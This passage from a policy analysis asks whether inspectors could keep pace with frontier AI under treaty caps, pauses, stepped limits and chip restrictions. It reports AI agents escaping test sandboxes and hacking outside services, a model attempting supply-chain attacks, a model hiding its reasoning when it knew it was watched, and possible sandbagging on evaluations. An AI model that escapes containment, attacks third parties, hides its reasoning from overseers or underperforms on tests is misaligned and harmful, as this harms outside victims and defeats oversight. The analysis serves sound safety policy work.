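Money could run short later. The United States and China would fund the technical body and would both have to agree on its budget, so either could hold back its funding without leaving the treaty. A limit that worked would also prevent the alarming new models that persuade governments to pay for testing. AI companies have already dropped commitments of this kind. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, but it rolled the promise back in February 2026, according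 to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

But a limit would free some experts. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could go back. Researchers without a frontier run to work on could write evaluations, if someone paid them and the inspectorate trusted people who might soon return to the companies it inspected.

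### Testing models as they train

For new models, MIRI's draft would largely solve the problem of access. Article IV entitles the technical body to request the finished model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Inspectors could test a model repeatedly as it trained and detect a new capability at about the time it appeared, as long as they had a test for it. Article XIII lets the body require evaluations, which its officials would run at its own facilities or on monitored clusters.

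The results would help the body decide how far to lower the thresholds as methods improved. The Director-General could make an urgent change at once, but it would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

Scher and colleagues say only that monitoring these mid-sized runs would keep the body "(somewhat) up to date" with algorithmic progress. Their caution is sensible, because monitored runs may use only approved methods, so the body would learn nothing from them about a method that a secret project kept to itself. Developers would also be tempted to make their models score badly, since a high score could lead to a lower cap. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might do the same in tests of AI research under its own scheme. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on such tasks and having AI systems search the company's research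 for signs that it had trained them to underperform.

Article XIII also leaves out the models that matter most. It covers models "created via declared training or post-training within the limits" of the treaty, but when the treaty took effect, the strongest models would be ones companies had already trained far above those limits. Unless an owner trained such a model further, the wording would give inspectors no clear right to test it. Scher and colleagues evidently want to cover these models, since their commentary cites a new prompting method that makes an old AI much better at some critical test. A real treaty would have to include them explicitly.

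Confidentiality could be a harder problem to fix. No country would get access to models it had not trained, and Article XIII lets the technical body give governments only a summary of the results. But Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China. As worded, this would give each government the detailed results of hacking tests on the other country's models, so both would have a reason to keep the tests shallow.

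### The pauses of 2026

Some small halts did happen in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company immediately stopped any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

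OpenAI's pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing while the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold. OpenAI has also said that it did not halt all research. The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with a critical level of hacking ability, and on 3 September it began releasing the model.

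Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day staff began to review test transcripts, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the real internet during some of the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models had resumed by 31 August, so outsiders could not carry out these tests for up to 39 days. The company later suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which models practise, for several weeks, but the rest of its training apparently continued.

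Testing an AI agent's hacking ability requires much the same things as training it to hack, namely an agent, a target and a score. If regulators stop dangerous training because agents might escape, they will tend to stop the tests too, unless they write an exemption and testers can contain the agents. OpenAI handled this fairly well by moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first.

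Government testers had trouble containing agents as well. UK AISI gives the models it tests open internet access and switches off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute said it still had security work to do.

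Such incidents slow down everyone who tests models. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have a model try to escape its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in, before the real evaluation begins. It also asks them to confirm that every challenge is solvable and to monitor all runs live. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors. A limit on training would not remove any of this extra work or computing.

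Pauses this short can show that a company can stop and restart a large run, and what its engineers do with the time, but not whether outside inspectors gain on the frontier. If time horizons double every four months, two weeks of progress add 8% to them and six weeks add about 27%. Errors in human completion times alone can shift METR's readings by a factor of 2.3, so no test would have detected a difference that small. The whole frontier also didn't have to stop, and as Rodriguez points out, rivals can release better models in every week that one company holds back.

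The Astra release shows how a company can use a pause to pass its own tests while an outside body finds something else. OpenAI designed a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. But UK AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

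The gap between 3 and 28 September overstates how late the institute was. The security company Socket had already described the evaluation by 8 September, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so at least some of the delay was in publishing the results. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

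An earlier freeze at Anthropic comes closer to showing what happens when the thing reviewers are checking stops changing. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its staff and tools could check them for broken tasks and chances to cheat. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and asked the people who had written the environments to test and repair them. They flagged over 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them.

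The reviewers caught up in about a month with a stock of environments that had stopped growing. But they worked for the company, had full access, and could pull any environment they distrusted. No outside inspector has all of those advantages. Even so, Anthropic later found that people had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and that its checks had missed other flawed environments.

### Can anyone measure the frontier?

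Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, doubts that inspectors would catch up while the limit held. ChinaTalk credits him with the argument that nobody can measure the frontier, though he apparently still prefers "pacing" to a pause. METR's 16-hour ceiling and the tests that models have saturated are good evidence for his doubt.

How much this matters depends on what the rules require inspectors to measure. Inspectors can enforce a FLOP cap without knowing what any model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they settled for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities before training it. Inspectors do need capability tests to decide when to lower the cap, but a rough yearly estimate might be enough.

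A rule that sets the pace of capability directly requires better measurement, but some slowdowns are large enough to detect. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. At half that speed, they grow 2.8-fold. METR's estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of their level, so a regulator could probably tell the two apart, as long as the tests still included tasks that models failed. If progress slowed by only a tenth, horizons would grow 6.5-fold, which would be very hard to distinguish from eightfold.

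The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its limits on research computing based on a combined measure such as Epoch AI's capability index, ideally with some private tests that are harder to game. Such a measure could support a correction every year or so, but hardly every month, because the index has the weaknesses of the tests that go into it.

More time would do less to answer Rodriguez's objection to safety checkpoints, the kind of limit that Amodei favours. Checkpoints are only as good as the safety tests behind them. She reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when someone told it that people were reading, and that testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A pause would let researchers study one such model for longer, but they might still not find a reliable way to test a model that knows it is being tested, so M might not rise at all for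 that part of the job.

### Five scenarios

This illustrative table combines the channels of progress with the inspectors' speed. Nearly every number in it is an assumption. Speeds are fractions of the frontier's recent speed. Inspectors start 12 months behind, and the third column gives the speed they would need to catch up within two years, which is the frontier's speed plus 0.5.

| Limit | Assumed frontier speed | Inspector speed needed | Weakest assumption |
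|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1.5 | Progress does not speed up, although METR found that it had roughly doubled at Anthropic |
| Training runs stop growing | 0.5 | 1 | Algorithms keep improving at their old rate, neither slowed by the limit nor sped up by AI researchers |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP, far below the frontier | 0.25, then 0.5 once legal runs match existing models | 0.75 at first | Existing models gain only about three months of progress a year from post-training, run-time computing and better harnesses |
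| The same cap with limits on research | 0.1 | 0.6 | Governments can find and deter hidden research |
| Full pause on training and research | 0 | 0.5 | Nobody cheats, and users find no better ways to run existing models |

If inspectors start only six months behind, the smallest gap that the evidence on long software tasks suggests, every speed in the third column falls by 0.25. The second row would also look better if companies' total computing stopped growing as early as 2027, because AI Futures estimates that the frontier would then advance at a quarter of its old speed.

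At the half speed assumed earlier, inspectors would catch up within two years only under a full pause. They would need 30 months under a low cap with limits on research and 48 months under the low cap alone, which would probably not slow the frontier for that long. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate of algorithmic progress, legal training runs would match existing models after about 32 months, when inspectors would have closed eight months of their 12-month lag. The frontier would then advance as fast as the inspectors, leaving them four months behind.

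These figures get much worse if the inspectors' agents stop improving along with the frontier. With h and a both at 0.25, catching up would take 48 months under a full pause and nearly six years under a cap with research limits. Under the cap alone, inspectors would have closed only two months of the 12-month gap by the time legal runs caught up. Doubling h, the part that depends on staff, money and access, would bring the catch-up time back to 24 months under a full pause and down to about 28 under a cap with research limits. If runs merely stopped growing, inspectors would still need eight years even with h doubled.

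## What happens to the lag when a limit ends or is broken?

Those catch-up times assume that the limit lasts as long as inspectors need it, usually two years or more. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists ways a limit on training compute could end suddenly. It could expire on a set date, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after a rival's Sputnik-like breakthrough. A country could also break the limit in secret.

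A developer that resumed training would have an overhang, meaning capability it could reach quickly because chips, data or methods had accumulated during the limit. Methods would accumulate under most proposals, since Barnett's study suggests that much research can continue even under a very tight cap. The first models trained after a limit could therefore improve on their predecessors by much more than any models inspectors have had to test.

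### Would progress catch up?

AI Impacts compares two simple models of how a company resumes after a two-year halt. In one, it jumps straight to where it would have been without the halt. In the other, it continues at its old rate and stays two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It would help to know how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been close to GPT-4, then compute matters most, and a company with a stockpile of chips can catch up at once. If it would have been much worse, a company also needs the methods and experience of the intervening years.

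Experience probably matters, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also speed up research, bring in revenue and attract staff, and a company that stops improving its models loses some of that. These losses would be smaller under the limits that governments are likely to adopt, because companies could still serve paying customers and would keep receiving revenue and user data.

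There is little historical evidence for a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searches several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and cars that used them broke the record repeatedly within two years, though they didn't quite reach the old trend. This is a weak precedent for AI, because far more people would spend heavily on AI than ever did on the record.

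The same post argues that governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. It also predicts that chips will improve more slowly if training stops, since AI is one of the main markets for them. The size of the slowdown depends on who buys the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing. A ban on frontier training that still allowed inference would therefore leave most of the demand in place, and the stock of chips would probably keep growing.

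### A two-year pause, with and without new chips

Suppose governments stop all frontier training for two years, and inspectors start 12 months of frontier progress behind. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes two growth rates that the AI Futures Project uses for the world's stock of AI computing. The fast rate is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold. The slow rate is 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and this example uses 0.2. Over two years, the stock grows 25-fold at the fast rate and 2.5-fold at the slow one.

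The example also assumes that the first run after the pause uses the same share of the stock as before, and that methods improve at half their old speed during the pause. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), ten times more training compute corresponds to a little over eight months of frontier progress.

| | No pause | Pause, stock grows fast | Pause, production limited |
|---|---|---|---|
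| Jump in the first new model | None | 18 months of progress (12 from chips, 6 from methods) | 10 months (3.5 from chips, 6.5 from methods) |
| Inspectors' lag after two years, at half the frontier's old speed | 24 months | 18 months | 10 months |
| The same, if their AI agents stop improving during a pause | 24 months | 24 months | 16 months |

If chip stocks grow quickly during the pause, inspectors end it further behind than they started. The lag is still six months shorter than it would have been without the pause, unless the inspectors' own agents made no progress, in which case the pause doesn't shorten it at all. Limiting chip production brings the lag below the initial 12 months, but only if inspectors maintain their speed.

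The jump would take time to arrive, because the first run takes months and, at 25 times the size of any before it, might go badly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product. That delay would be shorter after a pause in which companies had kept building data centres. According to the same article, OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate the jump would be about 12 months.

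If time horizons double every four months, an 18-month jump multiplies them by about 23. Inspectors whose tests had just reached 16-hour tasks would need tasks of around 360 hours, or nine working weeks. After a 10-month jump, they would need tasks of about 90 hours. They could write such tasks during the pause, but with no model able to do them, they could not check whether the tests worked.

Extra chips would also speed up the research that followed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing quadruples every year and whose research speed rises with the square root of the computing it uses. After two years the company would have 16 times as much computing, so if it went back to using half of it for research, it would move four times as fast as before at the same level of capability. AI Impacts points out that time is most valuable close to dangerous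 capability, when researchers have the most relevant models to study, and a burst of progress would shorten that period.

### A secret project has less and less far to go

Growing stocks of chips also make it easier to break a pause while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the same economist, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through learning from the leader, whose capability is F:

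growth of F_B each month = own research + 0.106 × (F − F_B)

The follower's own research speeds up as its computing grows. It also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, so it has less to learn as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumes research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to pass the frozen frontier. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. The leader has to discover the project and respond within that time, which the paper calls the response window.

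The paper then asks whether both countries would willingly keep such an agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up in the race. If monitoring turns up a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

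2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which works out as m ≥ 0.383 / w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. It shrinks to that length at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

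The paper chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and did not estimate them. It also assumes that findings are always true, that the leader can restart at once, that the planned pause lasts 36 months, and that the follower would always have 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. Changing the inputs moves the date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Period in which cooperation is supportable |
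|---|---|
| None | To month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | To month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | To month 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | To month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | To month 25.5 |
| The follower owes 41% of its initial progress to the leader, not 81% | To month 2.5 |
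| The paper's simulated catastrophe risks replace the milder ones in the game | Month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

If the leader needed more than about five months to restart, cooperation would fail from the first day. This is plausible, since a single frontier run can take about that long. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. Yet in its simulation, the leader waits out the whole pause and still reaches the final milestone first, because a follower that has pulled ahead has nobody left to learn from and slows down.

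The shrinking window is more credible than the date because it follows from growing computing power and a frozen frontier, whatever the payoffs are. In the model, the window would stay at 12 months if computing power stopped growing.

### Models that inspectors never see

If a training run is hidden, inspectors may have the right test ready but no model to run it on. The capability lag then lasts until somebody finds the project, gets access to the model and tests it. Finding the project could take far longer than the other two steps.

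*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause would take about 31 months on average to find a secret project. That level makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected for the full 12 months about 68% of the time. If the project was still hidden then, finding it would take another 31 months on average, because the model gives it the same chance of discovery every month. Inspectors could therefore be up to date on every declared model and still be years behind on a secret one.

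More AI inspectors would help little with finding undeclared computing capacity, because agents that test models or read training records need access to those models and records. They could help analysts sort through intelligence, but somebody has to collect it first. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that as dangerous training needs less computing, enforcement will fail at finding undeclared capacity before it fails at monitoring known sites or new chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that a pause can't stop every covert project and that the risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

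A hidden training run would also make the inspectors' good results misleading. If they reported that every known model was below the danger level, governments might relax or raise the cap even though an undeclared model was more capable than any the inspectors had tested. The report would therefore need to include an estimate of how likely it was that an undeclared model existed, and intelligence agencies know more about that than people who write tests.

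Inspectors can still prepare for a discovery by keeping tests in reserve that no declared model can pass. They could then measure a seized or surrendered model within weeks. In the paper's model, the follower slows down once it is ahead, so tests a little beyond the frozen frontier would often be enough. Inspectors would need harder tests for a follower that relied less on the leader.

### Raising the cap in steps

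Governments have more choices when they end a limit deliberately. AI Impacts advises them to decide in advance what will follow a ceiling. It prefers a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, to a ceiling that simply ends. A cap could rise by a fixed factor each time the newest models had passed their safety tests and inspectors still had other tests that those models failed.

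The first step would have to be lower to allow for improvements in methods. If methods improved sixfold during a two-year pause, a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP afterwards would match one of 10^27 from before the pause. Each further threefold rise in compute adds about four months of frontier progress, and inspectors moving at half the frontier's old speed would need eight months to cover it. They would need about three years to clear the 18-month overhang in the earlier example, and about 20 months to clear the 10-month one. Methods would keep improving during that time, so the steps would have to be smaller still.

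Regulators could also limit how much of its computing a company spends on research after a pause. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path exactly by spending an eighth of its computing on research instead of half. After a two-year delay, it would need to spend only about 3%.

Tying each step to tests gives inspectors a lot of power. A slow inspectorate would hold up a whole industry, and companies and governments would press it to approve the next step too early. Models that recognise tests could pass them without being safe, and companies could keep improving existing models between steps. If both the United States and China had to approve each step, as under MIRI's draft treaty, either could block one that would help the other more, while a secret project would go ahead without approval.

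IFP, an American think tank, proposes nearly the reverse. Regulators would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers. This would cost much less than a stepped cap if the danger never came. But if inspectors fell behind, an IFP threshold might never trigger, whereas a stepped cap would stay where it was. A regulator that expects to be late is therefore safer with the stepped cap, even if the cap proves unnecessary.

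### Limiting chip production

Restricting new chips would shrink the overhang, and the response window would close more slowly. Forethought argues against letting chips accumulate in its criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Under Plan A, computing would grow about 100-fold by 2033 while governments held back better software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks, roughly as long as METR needs to evaluate a single model. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks. The banned methods would make matters worse, since anyone who broke the deal could use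 them all at once.

Plan A's answer is to destroy chips built after the deal if it breaks down, partly through shutdown switches controlled by the rival, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. Forethought doubts that a government would go through with it, because destroying data centres would also do certain and immediate damage to its own economy, and a few days of hesitation might be too long.

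Forethought leans towards limiting chips at first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could build more chips later but would be unlikely to scrap valuable ones. It is unsure, though, and raises serious objections to its own view. Gaining capability from more computing is probably safer than gaining it from better methods, because large models can reason in words that people can read. Smaller models might get the same results through internal reasoning that people can't read, and inspectors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. New methods also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. And if the declared stock of chips stops growing, a hidden stock of any given size becomes a larger share of the world's computing.

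The cost to customers might be the biggest obstacle, though factories could keep making inference-only chips, as in the hardwired pause. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* (2026) still lists as an open question whether supporters of slowing down need a plan to pace chip accumulation.

### A fixed wait between training and use

Governments could instead let training resume but require a delay before anyone used the new model. The AI Futures Project's rule, for example, would require a nine-month delay before a model was used for AI research. Inspectors would have a guaranteed period to examine each new model. Unlike a stepped cap, the delay would not depend on anyone passing a test, so inspectors would face less pressure to approve models early.

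A wait before release works only if it is longer than the lag. If the lag were 18 months after a pause, a nine-month wait would let companies release models nine months before inspectors could measure them reliably. A wait slows the frontier only if companies need the new model to build the next one. AI Impacts notes that companies learn from training as well as from deployment, so a company barred only from releasing a model would keep improving. If the frontier returned to its old speed and inspectors moved at half that speed, their lag would grow by six months a year and eventually exceed any fixed wait. Regulators could lengthen the wait as the lag grew, but companies would hold increasingly powerful models that nobody outside had approved and that would be worth stealing.

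A delay that only one country adopts could be worse than no delay. In simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock*, it raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most in the final, most dangerous stretch, when the follower can catch up.
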